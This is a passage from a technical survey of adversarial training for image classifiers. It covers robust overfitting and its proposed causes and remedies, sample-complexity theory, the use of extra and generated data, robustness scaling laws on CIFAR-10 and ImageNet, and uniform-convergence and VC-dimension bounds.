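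Robust test accuracy declined in the same way under TRADES and under single-step training with a random start. Robust overfitting shows up only on images the network has not trained on, whereas a stronger attack exposes catastrophic overfitting even on the training images.

### Stopping early

Keeping the best checkpoint instead of the last one recovers the lost accuracy. Rice and colleagues found that doing this with PGD training matched almost all the gains that newer methods had claimed over it. On CIFAR-10, with the architecture and 20-step attack for which TRADES had reported 56.6%, plain PGD training reached 57.7% at its best checkpoint. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end, its accuracy fell to 49.4%. The released TRADES code stopped training one epoch after the first drop in the learning rate, so it used early stopping, although the paper did not present this as part of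 the method.

Choosing a checkpoint by its test accuracy slightly overstates the result, because the test set influences the choice. Rice and colleagues therefore chose the checkpoint using 1,000 images held out from the training set. For an 18-layer network, this checkpoint had 53.1% robust test accuracy, compared with 53.3% for the checkpoint that did best on the test set.

The other remedies they tried on that network were less effective. At the end of training, robust accuracy was 47.0% with the best $\ell_1$ penalty on the weights and 44.8% with the best $\ell_2$ penalty. Cutout, which blanks out a square of each training image, gave 51.2%, and mixup, which trains on blends of two images, gave 50.9%. None of these methods had a best checkpoint above 53.7%, so combining them with early stopping added almost nothing. The exception was training on extra images without human labels, which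 reached 59.8% at its best checkpoint. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), however, found that dropout, a standard technique that switches off random units during training, narrowed the robust gap on both SVHN and CIFAR-10.

Smoother learning-rate schedules made the decline more gradual, but each had a lower peak than the schedule with abrupt drops. Wider networks did better at both the best and the final checkpoint, but performance still fell between the two at every width. This is odd if overfitting is caused only by too much capacity, since a wider network and a longer run both allow a closer fit to the training set.

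### Why a smaller learning rate could hurt

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*, treat adversarial training as a game between an attacker, who changes the images, and a learner, who changes the weights. With a constant learning rate, robust test accuracy on CIFAR-10 did not decline during the run. When they lowered the rate at different epochs, the decline always began right after the cut, and larger cuts caused larger declines.

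One proposed explanation is that lowering the learning rate makes updates smaller, which lets the network fit fine local patterns that it could not fit before. One experiment tested later checkpoints on adversarial training examples that the network had misclassified at epoch 60. The checkpoints classified fewer than 25% of these examples correctly when the learning rate stayed constant, but most of the examples correctly after it dropped.

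Suppose the attack adds a fragile cat pattern to a training image of a dog. To fit this image, the network has to learn that the cat pattern means "dog". This association is false in general, and it lets an attacker make a real cat look like a dog by adding more cat patterns. If this happens, then the more dogs the network mistook for cats before the learning rate dropped, the more cats it should mistake for dogs on the test set afterwards. Wang and colleagues found this correlation across pairs of classes. It grew after the learning rate dropped and stayed near zero when the rate was constant.

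This is good evidence, because the prediction is specific and doesn't obviously follow from the other explanations. But the drop in learning rate can't be essential, because on SVHN Rice and colleagues saw robust overfitting begin before any drop, in runs that started at a rate of 0.01. The CIFAR-10 runs reached that rate after their first drop, so a low rate may be what matters.

Robust overfitting also depends on the strength of the attack. When Wang and colleagues increased the training radius, the overfitting worsened up to a radius of about 10/255 and then eased. They suggest that weak attacks leave few fragile patterns to memorise, while very strong ones produce examples that the network cannot fit even at a low learning rate.

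### Labels that demand too much confidence

Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, attribute robust overfitting to the one-hot labels normally used in training, which give probability 1 to the correct class and 0 to every other. Some images lie close to the boundary between classes, and their worst perturbed versions may be ambiguous. The network is still trained to classify them with full confidence, which it can do only by memorising them.

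Networks have the capacity to memorise training labels under attack. When Dong, Xu and colleagues gave CIFAR-10 images random labels, TRADES still fitted nearly all of them under attack. PGD training failed to converge on the same data, but it succeeded when they started with the clean loss and phased in the adversarial loss.

They offer two observations in support of their explanation. Robust overfitting does not occur at small radii, where one-hot labels are more reasonable. Two networks trained separately also largely agreed on which examples were hard, with a rank correlation of 0.85, so difficulty seems to be a property of the data. Neither observation shows that the labels cause the decline. A smaller radius makes the problem easier overall, and hard examples could do harm for reasons unrelated to their labels.

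Changing the targets tests the explanation more directly. Dong, Xu and colleagues added a penalty that keeps each prediction close to a running average of the network's earlier predictions for that image, a technique called temporal ensembling. On CIFAR-10 under ten-step PGD, the drop in robust accuracy from the best checkpoint to the final one shrank from 7.7 points to 1.0, and the best robust accuracy rose from 52.6% to 55.8%. The result is consistent with the explanation, but the penalty restrains fitting in general and might work even if the labels were harmless.

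### Hard examples or easy ones

If only some examples cause the decline, removing them should end it. Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training*, ranked training images by the share of epochs in which the network classified them correctly under attack, and called the lowest-ranked images low-quality. Many of these look ambiguous to a person, but few are mislabelled.

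Removing about 30% of the CIFAR-10 training set, starting with the lowest-ranked images, eliminated robust overfitting under PGD training. TRADES required removing about 50%. Removing the same number of images at random did not have this effect, so the smaller training set cannot explain the result. Removing up to 40% of the images lowered the best robust accuracy under PGD training by no more than a point. This is one of the stronger experiments on the subject, since it intervenes on the supposed cause and includes a suitable control. It doesn't show why these images do harm, but Dong, Liu and Shang conjecture that learning them makes the network forget robust features.

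Yu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion, and say they disagree with Dong, Xu and colleagues, who blame the hard examples. Robust overfitting disappeared when they dropped examples with a small adversarial loss, which the network already fits well. It remained when they dropped examples with a large adversarial loss from around epoch 100.

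Timing may explain part of the conflict. Yu and colleagues split the small-loss examples into those whose loss was already small before the learning rate dropped and those whose loss became small afterwards. The second group caused most of the harm. Some of that group are presumably hard examples that the network has just memorised, which would fit both of the other accounts. But then dropping the large-loss examples at epoch 100 should have helped, since it would have removed many of these hard examples before the network could memorise them.

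The experiment with small-loss examples also has a simpler interpretation. Training ignores an example once its loss is low enough, so it stops adjusting the network to fit that example more closely. This limits how closely the network can fit any image, which could prevent overfitting regardless of which examples cause it.

### Perturbations that become harder to learn from

In adversarial training, each weight update changes the perturbations and therefore the training data. Tian and Mao tested whether the perturbed data become harder to learn from. At regular checkpoints of a PGD training run, they used the current network to perturb both the training and test images. They then trained a new network from scratch on each set of perturbed training images, using standard training, and measured its error on the corresponding perturbed test images.

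On CIFAR-10, this error rose from 3.6% to 23.9% between checkpoints 80 and 120, as robust overfitting began. On CIFAR-100 it rose from 19% to 49%. On MNIST, where robust overfitting did not occur, it stayed low throughout. Stronger weight decay lowered both this error and the robust generalisation gap. The new networks start from random weights, so the effect must come from the perturbed images and not the original network's weights.

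Tian and Mao attribute the change to what they call local dispersion. They start PGD from two random points near the same image and take the average squared distance $\gamma$ between the two results. This distance grew during training, even though the perturbations themselves became shorter. Their bound on the generalisation gap of the new network contains the term

$$\frac{2\beta}{\sqrt m}\Big(\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\gamma}+\sqrt d\,\epsilon\Big),$$

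where $\beta$ is the Lipschitz constant of the loss and $m$ is the number of training examples. The rest of the bound does not depend on the attack. Dispersion can explain only so much here. Each perturbed value stays within an interval of width $2\epsilon$, so $\gamma$ cannot exceed $2d\epsilon^2$, and for a fixed $\beta$ the term can grow by a factor of at most $1+\sqrt2$, or about 2.4. The measured error on CIFAR-10 grew more than sixfold.

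Tian's later thesis, *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Models*, traces robust overfitting to the step in PGD that keeps only the sign of each gradient value. This can't be the whole cause, because Rice and colleagues also found robust overfitting under $\ell_2$ attacks, which normally follow the gradient without taking signs. The thesis does extend its analysis to a broader class of PGD-like attacks.

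### Features shared between classes

In another proposed explanation of robust overfitting, Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, argue that the network first learns features shared between classes and later discards them. For example, cars and lorries both have wheels, so a wheel is evidence against "frog" but does not settle which vehicle an image shows.

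To measure this, they look at the last layer. If $g_j(x)$ is the value of feature $j$ and $W_{ij}$ its weight in the score of class $i$, then $g_j(x)W_{ij}$ is the amount that the feature adds to that score. They average these amounts over attacked test images from class $i$, which gives a vector $A_i$, and compare classes by the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

$$C_{ij}=\frac{A_i\cdot A_j}{\|A_i\|_2\,\|A_j\|_2}.$$

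A high value means the network relies on many of the same features for both classes. In a 200-epoch run on CIFAR-10, the sum of the positive values over all pairs of classes rose until the most robust checkpoint, at epoch 108, and was much lower by the end of the run.

Wei and colleagues attribute the fall to the one-hot labels. A wheel raises the score for "lorry" even when the image shows a car, which adds a little to the loss. Early in training, wheels still lower the loss overall because they help the network recognise a vehicle. Once the loss is small, the network can lower it further by relying on features that only cars have, even though wheels would help it on new images. Distillation relaxes the labels by training the network partly on another network's output probabilities. With it, the use of shared features barely changed between the best and the last checkpoint, and robust overfitting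 was mild.

The test result is consistent with the explanation, but the test does not isolate the effect of shared features, because distillation changes the targets for every image. The loss of shared features could also be a result of memorisation rather than its cause.

### How far the explanations agree

Most of these accounts could describe different parts of one process. A lower learning rate lets the network fit attacked examples that it previously got wrong. One-hot labels push it to fit them with full confidence, and the ambiguous examples take longest to fit. The network may learn false associations and neglect shared features as it fits these. Tian and Mao suspect that the decision boundary also becomes more complicated, which would explain why perturbations of the same image begin to point in different directions. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness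 in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) proposes that ordinary, robust and catastrophic overfitting all involve a sudden jump in confidence on certain training examples.

The accounts do differ, however, on which examples matter, and nobody has shown how much each part contributes. They also all address the decline more than the gap between training and test. Even if they were right and training avoided the decline, the CIFAR-10 network of Rice and colleagues would still misclassify 43% of test images under attack.

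### Remedies and what they leave

Early stopping leaves training unchanged and selects the network before its robustness deteriorates. The selected network can have somewhat lower clean accuracy than the final one. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, an 18-layer PGD-trained network had 81.6% clean accuracy at its most robust checkpoint and 84.7% at the end of training.

Other remedies try to prevent the decline. Several aim for flat regions of the loss, where small changes to the weights raise the loss only slightly. Dong, Xu and colleagues found some support for this approach by comparing networks trained on true and random labels. Flatness with respect to the weights tracked the robust generalisation gap better than the size of the weights or the curvature of the loss with respect to the input, neither of which tracked it reliably.

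Adversarial weight perturbation is designed to flatten the loss around the weights directly. Before each update, it shifts the weights slightly in a direction that raises the adversarial loss, computes the gradient there, and then removes the shift. CutMix, a stronger form of data augmentation, pastes part of one training image into another and mixes their labels in proportion. MLCAT, by Yu and colleagues, raises the loss of examples that have become too easy, in one version by perturbing the weights. ReBAT, by Wang and colleagues, combines weight averaging with a smaller drop in the learning rate and a penalty for predictions that differ from those of the averaged network.

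Wang and colleagues compared these methods on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255. The figures are accuracy under AutoAttack at the best and final checkpoints:

| Method | 18-layer network, best | Final | Wide network, best | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 47.5% | 42.3% | 51.9% | 45.9% |
| Weight averaging | 49.9% | 43.8% | 52.7% | 46.3% |
| Temporal ensembling | 50.1% | 49.1% | 52.9% | 50.6% |
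| Adversarial weight perturbation | 50.1% | 49.9% | 53.3% | 53.4% |
| MLCAT with weight perturbation | 50.7% | 50.3% | 54.7% | 54.6% |
| Weight averaging and CutMix | 49.7% | 49.6% | 55.1% | 53.6% |
| ReBAT | 51.1% | 51.2% | 54.8% | 54.8% |
| ReBAT and CutMix | 50.2% | 50.2% | 55.8% | 55.7% |

Weight averaging alone raises the peak but does not stop the decline, because the weights being averaged eventually deteriorate. Adversarial weight perturbation removes nearly all of the decline on both networks. CutMix helps the wide network more than the small one, which seems to lack the capacity to fit its heavily altered images in 200 epochs. Extending training to 500 epochs improved the small network trained with ReBAT and CutMix from 50.2% to 51.3%, so longer training can help once robust overfitting is controlled.

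Peak scores improve much less than final scores. On the wide network, the best combination finishes almost 10 points above plain PGD training, but its best checkpoint is less than 4 points above that of PGD training with early stopping. That checkpoint misclassifies 14% of test images without an attack and 44% under attack.

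## How much data robustness needs

Preventing robust overfitting still leaves a large gap between robust accuracy on training and test images, possibly because the training sets are large enough for clean accuracy but too small for robustness. The sample complexity of a task is the smallest number $n$ of training examples with which some learning algorithm reaches a chosen error rate on new data. Robust sample complexity has the same definition, with robust error in place of clean error. Robust error is never below clean error, so robust learning needs at least as many examples as ordinary learning, and how many more it needs depends on the data.

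### Two Gaussian classes

Schmidt and colleagues worked out the difference for two overlapping Gaussian classes. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the input is

$$x=y\,\theta^*+\sigma g,$$

where $\theta^*$ is an unknown vector of length $\sqrt d$ and $g$ is standard Gaussian noise, independent in each coordinate. A typical coordinate of $\theta^*$ has size 1, while $\sigma$ can be as large as a constant times $d^{1/4}$. For an input the size of a CIFAR-10 image, with $d=3{,}072$, take $\sigma=4.8$. A single coordinate then predicts the class correctly only 58% of the time.

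One training example is still enough for high clean accuracy. Use $w=y_1x_1$ as the weights of a linear classifier, so that $w$ equals $\theta^*$ plus noise. Its clean error is

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{w\cdot\theta^*}{\sigma\|w\|_2}\right)\approx\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\sqrt d}{\sigma\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}}\right),$$

which is about 0.9% here. The weights consist mostly of noise, but this noise is independent of the noise in a new input. Over 3,072 coordinates the noise largely cancels while the signal adds up.

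Under attack, the noise in the weights no longer cancels, because an $\ell_\infty$ attacker lowers the score by $\epsilon\|w\|_1$, the sum of the weights' absolute values, noise included, times $\epsilon$. If each coordinate of $\theta^*$ is $\pm1$, the weights average 3.9 in absolute value. At $\epsilon=0.25$, the attack removes about $0.98d$ from an average score of $d$, and accuracy falls to about 50%, which is chance. Averaging $y_ix_i$ over $n$ examples shrinks the noise in the weights by a factor of $\sqrt n$. The same calculation gives a robust error below 1% with five examples at $\epsilon=0.25$, and with about fourteen at $\epsilon=0.5$.

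Schmidt and colleagues prove the general pattern. For radii up to $\tfrac14d^{-1/4}$, one example still suffices. From there up to $\epsilon=\tfrac14$, averaging works if $n$ is at least a constant times $\epsilon^2\sqrt d$. In the other direction, when $\sigma$ is of order $d^{1/4}$, every learning algorithm has an expected robust error of almost one half if

$$n\le c\,\frac{\epsilon^2\sqrt d}{\log d}.$$

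At a fixed radius, robust learning therefore needs about $\sqrt d$ times as many examples as ordinary learning, ignoring constants and logarithms. For $d=3{,}072$ that factor is 55. The radius matters too. At $\epsilon=0.25$ the product $\epsilon^2\sqrt d$ is only 3.5, which is why five examples were enough above.

The proof of the lower bound treats $\theta^*$ as a random draw from a standard Gaussian. After $n$ examples, the best estimate of $\theta^*$ is some vector $\bar z$. Given the training data, new positive inputs scatter around $\bar z$ and new negative inputs scatter around $-\bar z$, with the same spread. The attacker subtracts $\bar z$ from positive inputs and adds it to negative ones. Both classes then have the same distribution, so no classifier can separate them. The attack is within the limit if no coordinate of $\bar z$ exceeds $\epsilon$, which is likely when there are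 few examples, because the estimate then stays close to zero. This gives

$$\text{expected robust error}\;\ge\;\tfrac12\,\Pr\!\left[\sqrt{\tfrac{n}{\sigma^2+n}}\;\|v\|_\infty\le\epsilon\right],$$

where $v$ is a standard Gaussian vector. One perturbation per class defeats every algorithm, so even this simple model has adversarial examples that transfer between classifiers.

The bound is weak in 3,072 dimensions, the size of a CIFAR-10 image. The largest of 3,072 standard Gaussian values is typically about 3.7. With $\sigma=4.8$ and one example, the largest coordinate of $\bar z$ is about 0.75, so the proof rules out learning from one example only when the radius is about 0.75 or more. The theorem describes how the data requirement grows with dimension but does not give a usable number for a particular dataset.

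### Black and white pixels

For other data, the need for extra examples can disappear. In a second model by Schmidt and colleagues, each coordinate $x_i$ is $\pm1$ and equals $y\theta^*_i$ with probability $\tfrac12+\tau$, where each $\theta^*_i$ is $\pm1$. If $\tau$ is at least a constant times $d^{-1/4}$, one example is again enough for low clean error. With $d=3{,}072$ and $\tau=0.1$, each coordinate matches $y\theta^*_i$ 60% of the time, and the classifier $w=y_1x_1$ has a clean error of about 1%.

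This classifier has an average score of $4\tau^2d$, or $0.04d$, and an attacker can lower it by $\epsilon d$, so a change of 0.04 per coordinate is enough to reduce accuracy to about half. More data helps, but Schmidt and colleagues prove that every linear classifier needs on the order of $\epsilon^2d/\log d$ examples. Linear classifiers can withstand radii of order $d^{-1/4}$, so they again need about $\sqrt d$ examples.

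A simple nonlinear step removes the need for extra data. Before classification, it replaces each coordinate that is zero or more with $+1$ and every other coordinate with $-1$. The original values are all $\pm1$, so no change smaller than 1 can alter the result. The classifier learned from one example then has the same error with or without an attack, for any $\epsilon<1$.

MNIST resembles this model because most of its pixels are nearly black or white. Schmidt and colleagues replaced the first layer of an MNIST network with a fixed thresholding layer, and the network then needed significantly fewer examples to become robust. At a radius of 0.1, ordinary training with this layer came close to the best robustness reported at the time. The same change made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, where pixels take many intermediate values.

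They also trained networks on random subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. On all three datasets, the networks needed many more training images to reach a given accuracy under attack than to reach it on clean images. SVHN has over 600,000 training images, enough to show that clean accuracy stopped improving with more data well before robust accuracy did.

The two models have the same clean sample complexity but very different robust ones, so a dataset that is easy to learn without an adversary can still be easy or hard to learn robustly. The amount of data also depends on the classifier, since a linear classifier needs more examples than one that thresholds its input. Schmidt and colleagues suggested that CIFAR-10 might be too small to train a standard convolutional network robustly. Their theorem doesn't establish this, because photographs are not Gaussian and an architecture suited to them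 might reduce the number of examples needed, as thresholding does for binary pixels.

### When more examples hurt

More data does not always help an adversarially trained model on clean inputs. In *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (2020), Chen, Min and colleagues studied two Gaussian classes whose means have coordinates $\pm\mu_j$, with $\mu_j\ge0$. They used the linear loss $-y\,w\cdot x$ and kept each weight between $-W$ and $W$. Their "gap" is the robust model's clean test loss minus the ordinary model's, so it is different from the robust generalisation gap.

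Let $\bar u_j$ be the average of $y_ix_{ij}$ over the training set. Ordinary training sets $w_j=W\,\mathrm{sign}(\bar u_j)$. Adversarial training subtracts $\epsilon|w_j|$ from the benefit of using a coordinate, so

$$w_j=\begin{cases}W\,\mathrm{sign}(\bar u_j)&\text{if }|\bar u_j|>\epsilon,\\0&\text{if }|\bar u_j|<\epsilon.\end{cases}$$

As $n$ grows, $\bar u_j$ converges to $\mu_j$. If $\mu_j<\epsilon$, the robust model eventually ignores the coordinate, even though it helps predict the class. With little data, the magnitude of $\bar u_j$ sometimes exceeds $\epsilon$ by chance, and the model then uses the coordinate. This helps on average because $\bar u_j$ has the right sign more often than the wrong one. For one coordinate with mean 1, noise of standard deviation 2, $W=1$ and $\epsilon=1.5$, the robust model's expected clean margin falls from about 0.30 after one training example to below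 0.01 after a hundred, while the ordinary model's rises from 0.38 to 1.

Chen and colleagues prove that the gap keeps widening with $n$ when $\epsilon$ exceeds every $\mu_j$. When $\epsilon$ is below all the nonzero $\mu_j$, the gap first widens and then shrinks to zero. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (Min, Chen and Karbasi, 2020) shows for the same setup that the robust model's own clean loss eventually rises with more data if the attacker is strong enough.

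Min and colleagues also describe a middle regime, with $\epsilon$ slightly below the class means, in which the clean loss falls, rises and falls again. This regime does not follow from the objective they state. If $\epsilon<\mu_j$, more data makes $\bar u_j$ more likely to exceed $\epsilon$ and less likely to fall below $-\epsilon$, so the expected clean loss falls with every added example. Chen and colleagues' limit for the gap under a strong attacker is also twice what zero weights would produce. Both discrepancies would arise if the weights changed sign where they should go to zero. The result for strong attackers still holds when this is corrected.

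A second example from Min and colleagues counts errors instead of using a linear loss. The data are pairs of points at heights $\mu$ and $-\mu$, one pair in each of $N$ columns, and the classifier's boundary can have a different height in each column. In a column without training examples, the boundary stays at zero and separates the two points. If $\epsilon>2\mu$ and the training set contains the upper point, the boundary has to drop below the lower point to protect the upper one against every permitted change, so the classifier gets the lower point wrong. Each newly sampled column therefore reduces clean accuracy.

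These results don't contradict Schmidt and colleagues, whose theorem concerns robust error. That theorem gives a sample requirement of order $\sqrt d$, although both later papers state it as $d$. The later results also assume an attacker who can erase the difference between the class means in the affected coordinates, so no classifier could use those coordinates robustly. Attacks at the usual radii on image benchmarks should not erase whole objects, but they can erase small patterns that help to predict the class. More data only makes adversarial training more likely to ignore these patterns.

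### Images without labels

Collecting more images is much cheaper if nobody has to label them. In the Gaussian model, robust learning needs more examples but not more labels. A classifier trained on one labelled example is right about 99% of the time on clean inputs, so it can label the other examples. Its mistakes shrink the average of $y_ix_i$ by only about 2%, and that average still gives a robust classifier.

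Carmon and colleagues added images without human labels to the training data in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019). RobustBench lists their CIFAR-10 network at 59.53% accuracy under AutoAttack at radius 8/255. The TRADES network from the same year, which had no extra data, has 53.08%, though its architecture differs. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) allows a closer comparison between two networks with the same architecture. The one trained on CIFAR-10 alone reached 57.20%, and the one trained with additional data reached 65.88%. Clean accuracy also rose, from 85.29% to 91.10%.

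### Generated images and the CIFAR-10 record

Since 2021, most of the progress on CIFAR-10 has come with images made by generative models. These scores from RobustBench trace the record at radius 8/255, along with some other important entries:

| Year | Extra training images | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | None (PGD training) | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | None (TRADES) | 84.92% | 53.08% |
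| 2019 | Real, without human labels | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | Real | 91.10% | 65.88% |
| 2021 | Real | 92.23% | 66.58% |
| 2021 | 100 million generated | 88.74% | 66.11% |
| 2023 | 50 million generated | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | 300 million generated | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The 2023 entry used the same architecture as the 2021 entry and half as many generated images, but scored over 4 points higher. It comes from *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, which attributes the gain to better diffusion models. The 2024 entry is Bartoldson and colleagues' network.

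At least one later network scores higher. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reported 74.97% accuracy under AutoAttack (74.94% in one table) and 95.76% clean accuracy. It used 50 million generated images and a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. RobustBench does not list this network. According to *VanillaBench* (2026), its leaderboard for this setting held 98 robust models, none published after 2024, so it no longer tracks the record reliably.

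Wu and colleagues also varied the share of generated images while keeping the length of training fixed. With a smaller transformer, accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack was 56.9% with only real images, 71.3% with 50% generated images, 73.8% with 90% and 73.6% with 100%. Wu and colleagues did not stop training early, and the network without generated images was trained on the same 50,000 real images about a thousand times, so robust overfitting may account for some of the 17-point difference.

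It is puzzling that generated images can make up for a shortage of data. According to Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, the 2023 method uses no additional real images to train its diffusion model, so everything the classifier learns about CIFAR-10 comes from the original training set. A lower bound like that of Schmidt and colleagues applies to every algorithm, including one that trains a generator and then samples from it. The 47% that adversarial training reached in 2018 was therefore below what 50,000 images allow, because training directly on those images left much of their information about robust classification unused.

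It isn't clear how the generated images help. Huang and colleagues suspect that their quality, a common explanation, may not be the most important factor, and note earlier evidence that generated images are easier to classify than real ones. During adversarial training, they also pushed the classifier's internal features on attacked images towards the features that the diffusion model computes for the same images. Without any generated images, this raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 55.3% to 57.7% on CIFAR-10. With 50 million generated images, it raised a transformer's score from 71.3% to 72.0%. On ImageNet at radius 4/255, 4 million generated images raised a convolutional network's score from 49.4% to 54.3%, and adding the feature matching raised it to 56.4%.

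### Scaling laws for robustness

Bartoldson and colleagues tested how much additional computation and data could improve robustness. They carried out 238 training runs on CIFAR-10, using networks of eight sizes and synthetic datasets of seven quality levels. They measured quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is zero for a perfect match. Their generators' FIDs ranged from 1.65 to 35.5.

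They fitted several formulas to the test loss. In the main one, $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training images and $F$ is the FID:

$$L(N,D,F)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B(1+F)^{\zeta}}{D^{\beta}}+E(1+F)^{\eta}.$$

The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the number of images grows. The third is a floor that only better images can lower, down to $E$ for a perfect generator. The fitted values are $A=6.69$, $B=9.89$, $E=0.48$, $\alpha=0.24$, $\beta=0.23$, $\zeta=-0.28$ and $\eta=0.16$. The loss is the TRADES loss, so Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a straight line to convert it to accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack:

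$$\text{accuracy}\approx1.2575-0.7496\,L.$$

Progress is slow because the exponents are small. Halving both of the first two terms takes a network about 18 times as large and 20 times as many images, or roughly 370 times the computation. Even with infinite computation and perfect images, accuracy is predicted to plateau at 89.8%, with a loss of 0.48. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance on attacked images would take about $10^{30}$ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest AI chips of the time.

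The formula also roughly estimates how much of the shortfall comes from a lack of images. For the record network, with 366 million parameters and 500 million training images (some of them repeats), the formula predicts about 74%, which is 16 points below the plateau. The network's size accounts for about 4 of those points, the number of images for 6 and their quality for another 6. Unlimited images of the same quality would therefore raise this network only to about 79%.

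### Testing the extrapolation

The formula works well for short extrapolations. It predicted the loss for two datasets that Bartoldson and colleagues had left out of the fit. The record run used about six times as much computation as the largest run behind the formula, and its 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack is still close to the predicted 74%. Accuracy under the PGD attack tends to be about a point higher. Bartoldson and colleagues also used their laws to choose a better balance between network size and data. They reached 71.59% with the same amount of computation as the previous record run, about a point more than that run, using a network less than a third of the size.

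The estimate of $10^{30}$ operations is much less certain. The largest training run used to fit the main formula took about $2.5\times10^{20}$ operations, so the estimate extrapolates by a factor of several billion. It also assumes perfect images, which none of the runs had.

The published constants don't quite support the estimate either. At $10^{30}$ operations, with perfect images and the best split between network size and data, they give an accuracy of 88.7%. The formula's ceiling is 89.8%, which is below the human figure of 90.46%, an average from a small study by Bartoldson and colleagues. Rounding of the constants could explain this small gap. But near a plateau, a small change in the target greatly changes the required computation, so the exponent of 30 has little meaning. With images of FID 1.76, close to the best in the study, the ceiling is only about 84%.

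The plateau depends on the choice of formula. A second formula, which lets low-quality data cause overfitting sooner, has a floor of 0.52 for perfect images, equivalent to about 87%. A plain power law with no floor predicts a loss of 0.50 at $10^{25}$ operations with images of FID 1.76, which is below the main formula's floor of 0.56 for those images. All the runs are far from any plateau, so they can't be used to determine which formula is right.

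A change of architecture also shifts the curve. All 238 runs used wide residual networks. For a network of this kind that matches Wu and colleagues' best transformer in size, amount of training and image quality, the formula predicts about 73% under PGD. The transformer scored 74.97% under AutoAttack, a harder test. The difference is small, but gaining two points on this curve takes many times more computation. The scaling laws are therefore best read as a forecast for one family of networks trained in one way. They are good evidence that adding computation to the 2024 recipe brings slow gains, but weak evidence for a limit near 90%.

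### A billion real images

Adversarial training on a much larger set of real images has also brought large gains. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues trained on DataComp-1B, a set of about 1.3 billion web images with captions instead of class labels. They used the text encoder of CLIP, a model that maps images and text to comparable vectors, and trained the network to match each attacked image to its own caption rather than to the captions of other images in the batch.

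The AdvXL method reduces computation by doing most of the training on small images with a weak attack. The first stage uses images of 112 by 112 pixels and one attack step, and a much shorter second stage uses 224 by 224 pixels and three steps. In tests on ImageNet with a smaller transformer, shrinking the images in the first stage cut that stage's computation to a quarter and lowered accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack from 54.5% to 52.5%. Skipping the second stage lowered this accuracy to 39.3%. Using three attack steps instead of one in the first stage doubled the computation and brought no improvement.

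The largest AdvXL network, with about a billion parameters, reached 71.0% under AutoAttack on ImageNet at radius 4/255, 11.4 points above the previous record. It also beat earlier $\ell_\infty$-trained networks under $\ell_2$ and $\ell_1$ attacks. Wang and colleagues followed RobustBench's procedure, which uses 5,000 validation images. AdvXL is not on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, which ranks only networks tested on that dataset. Its ImageNet score is not comparable with the CIFAR-10 scores because the ImageNet radius is half as large and the task has a hundred times as many classes.

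AdvXL shows that adversarial training can still improve a great deal with far more than ImageNet's 1.3 million training images. But its record run also used a larger network than any previous adversarially trained one, the largest of which had about 200 million parameters, so the 11.4-point gain can't be credited to data alone.

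## Bounds that hold for every network in a class

The Gaussian theorem of Schmidt and colleagues gives the number of examples that robust learning needs for one known distribution. Nobody knows the distribution of photographs, so researchers have also looked for bounds on the robust generalisation gap that hold for any distribution. These bounds depend on the hypothesis class, the set of functions that training can choose from, such as all networks with a given architecture.

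If a classifier is fixed in advance, its observed rate of robust errors on 50,000 independent examples is within 0.7 percentage points of its true rate with 99% probability. This bound doesn't apply to a network trained on those examples, because training selects it for doing well on them. Uniform convergence bounds the gap between the observed and true rates for every function in the class at once, including whichever one training returns.

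If the class has $N$ members, then with 99% probability all of them satisfy

$$\tilde R(f)-\tilde R_n(f)\le\sqrt{\frac{\ln N+4.6}{2n}}$$

when the loss counts errors. The same bound holds for clean errors. A network with a million 32-bit parameters belongs to a class of at most $2^{32{,}000{,}000}$ members, so with 50,000 examples the bound is about 15. A difference between two error rates can't exceed 1, so this bound is vacuous: it is true but says nothing. It falls below 1 only with more than 11 million examples.

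### VC dimension

A class with real-valued parameters is infinite, so theorists count the labellings it can produce instead of counting its members. A class shatters a set of inputs if it contains a classifier for every way of labelling them $+1$ or $-1$. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. Classifiers that answer $+1$ above some threshold on a line have VC dimension 1, because they can give a single point either label but can't label the left of two points $+1$ and the right one $-1$.

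A class is learnable in this theory if, for any target error and confidence, some finite number of examples is enough to reach both, whatever the distribution. In ordinary classification, a class is learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite, and minimising the training error is then enough to learn it.

A proper learner must return a member of the class, while an improper learner may return any function. Adversarial training is proper because it returns a network with the chosen architecture. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, proved that, unlike in standard classification, there are classes of VC dimension 1 for which no number of examples is enough for a proper learner to succeed at robust classification, even though the class contains a perfectly robust classifier.

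### How minimising robust training error can fail

The class is built from $3m$ inputs whose norm balls don't overlap, and it contains one classifier for each choice of $m$ balls. Each classifier labels all $3m$ inputs $+1$ but has $m$ faults, one in each of its chosen balls. A fault is a single point that the classifier labels $-1$, and no two classifiers share a fault.

The VC dimension of the class is at most 1. To shatter two points, the class would need one classifier that labels both $-1$ and another that labels only the first $-1$. The construction rules this out because no two classifiers label the same point $-1$.

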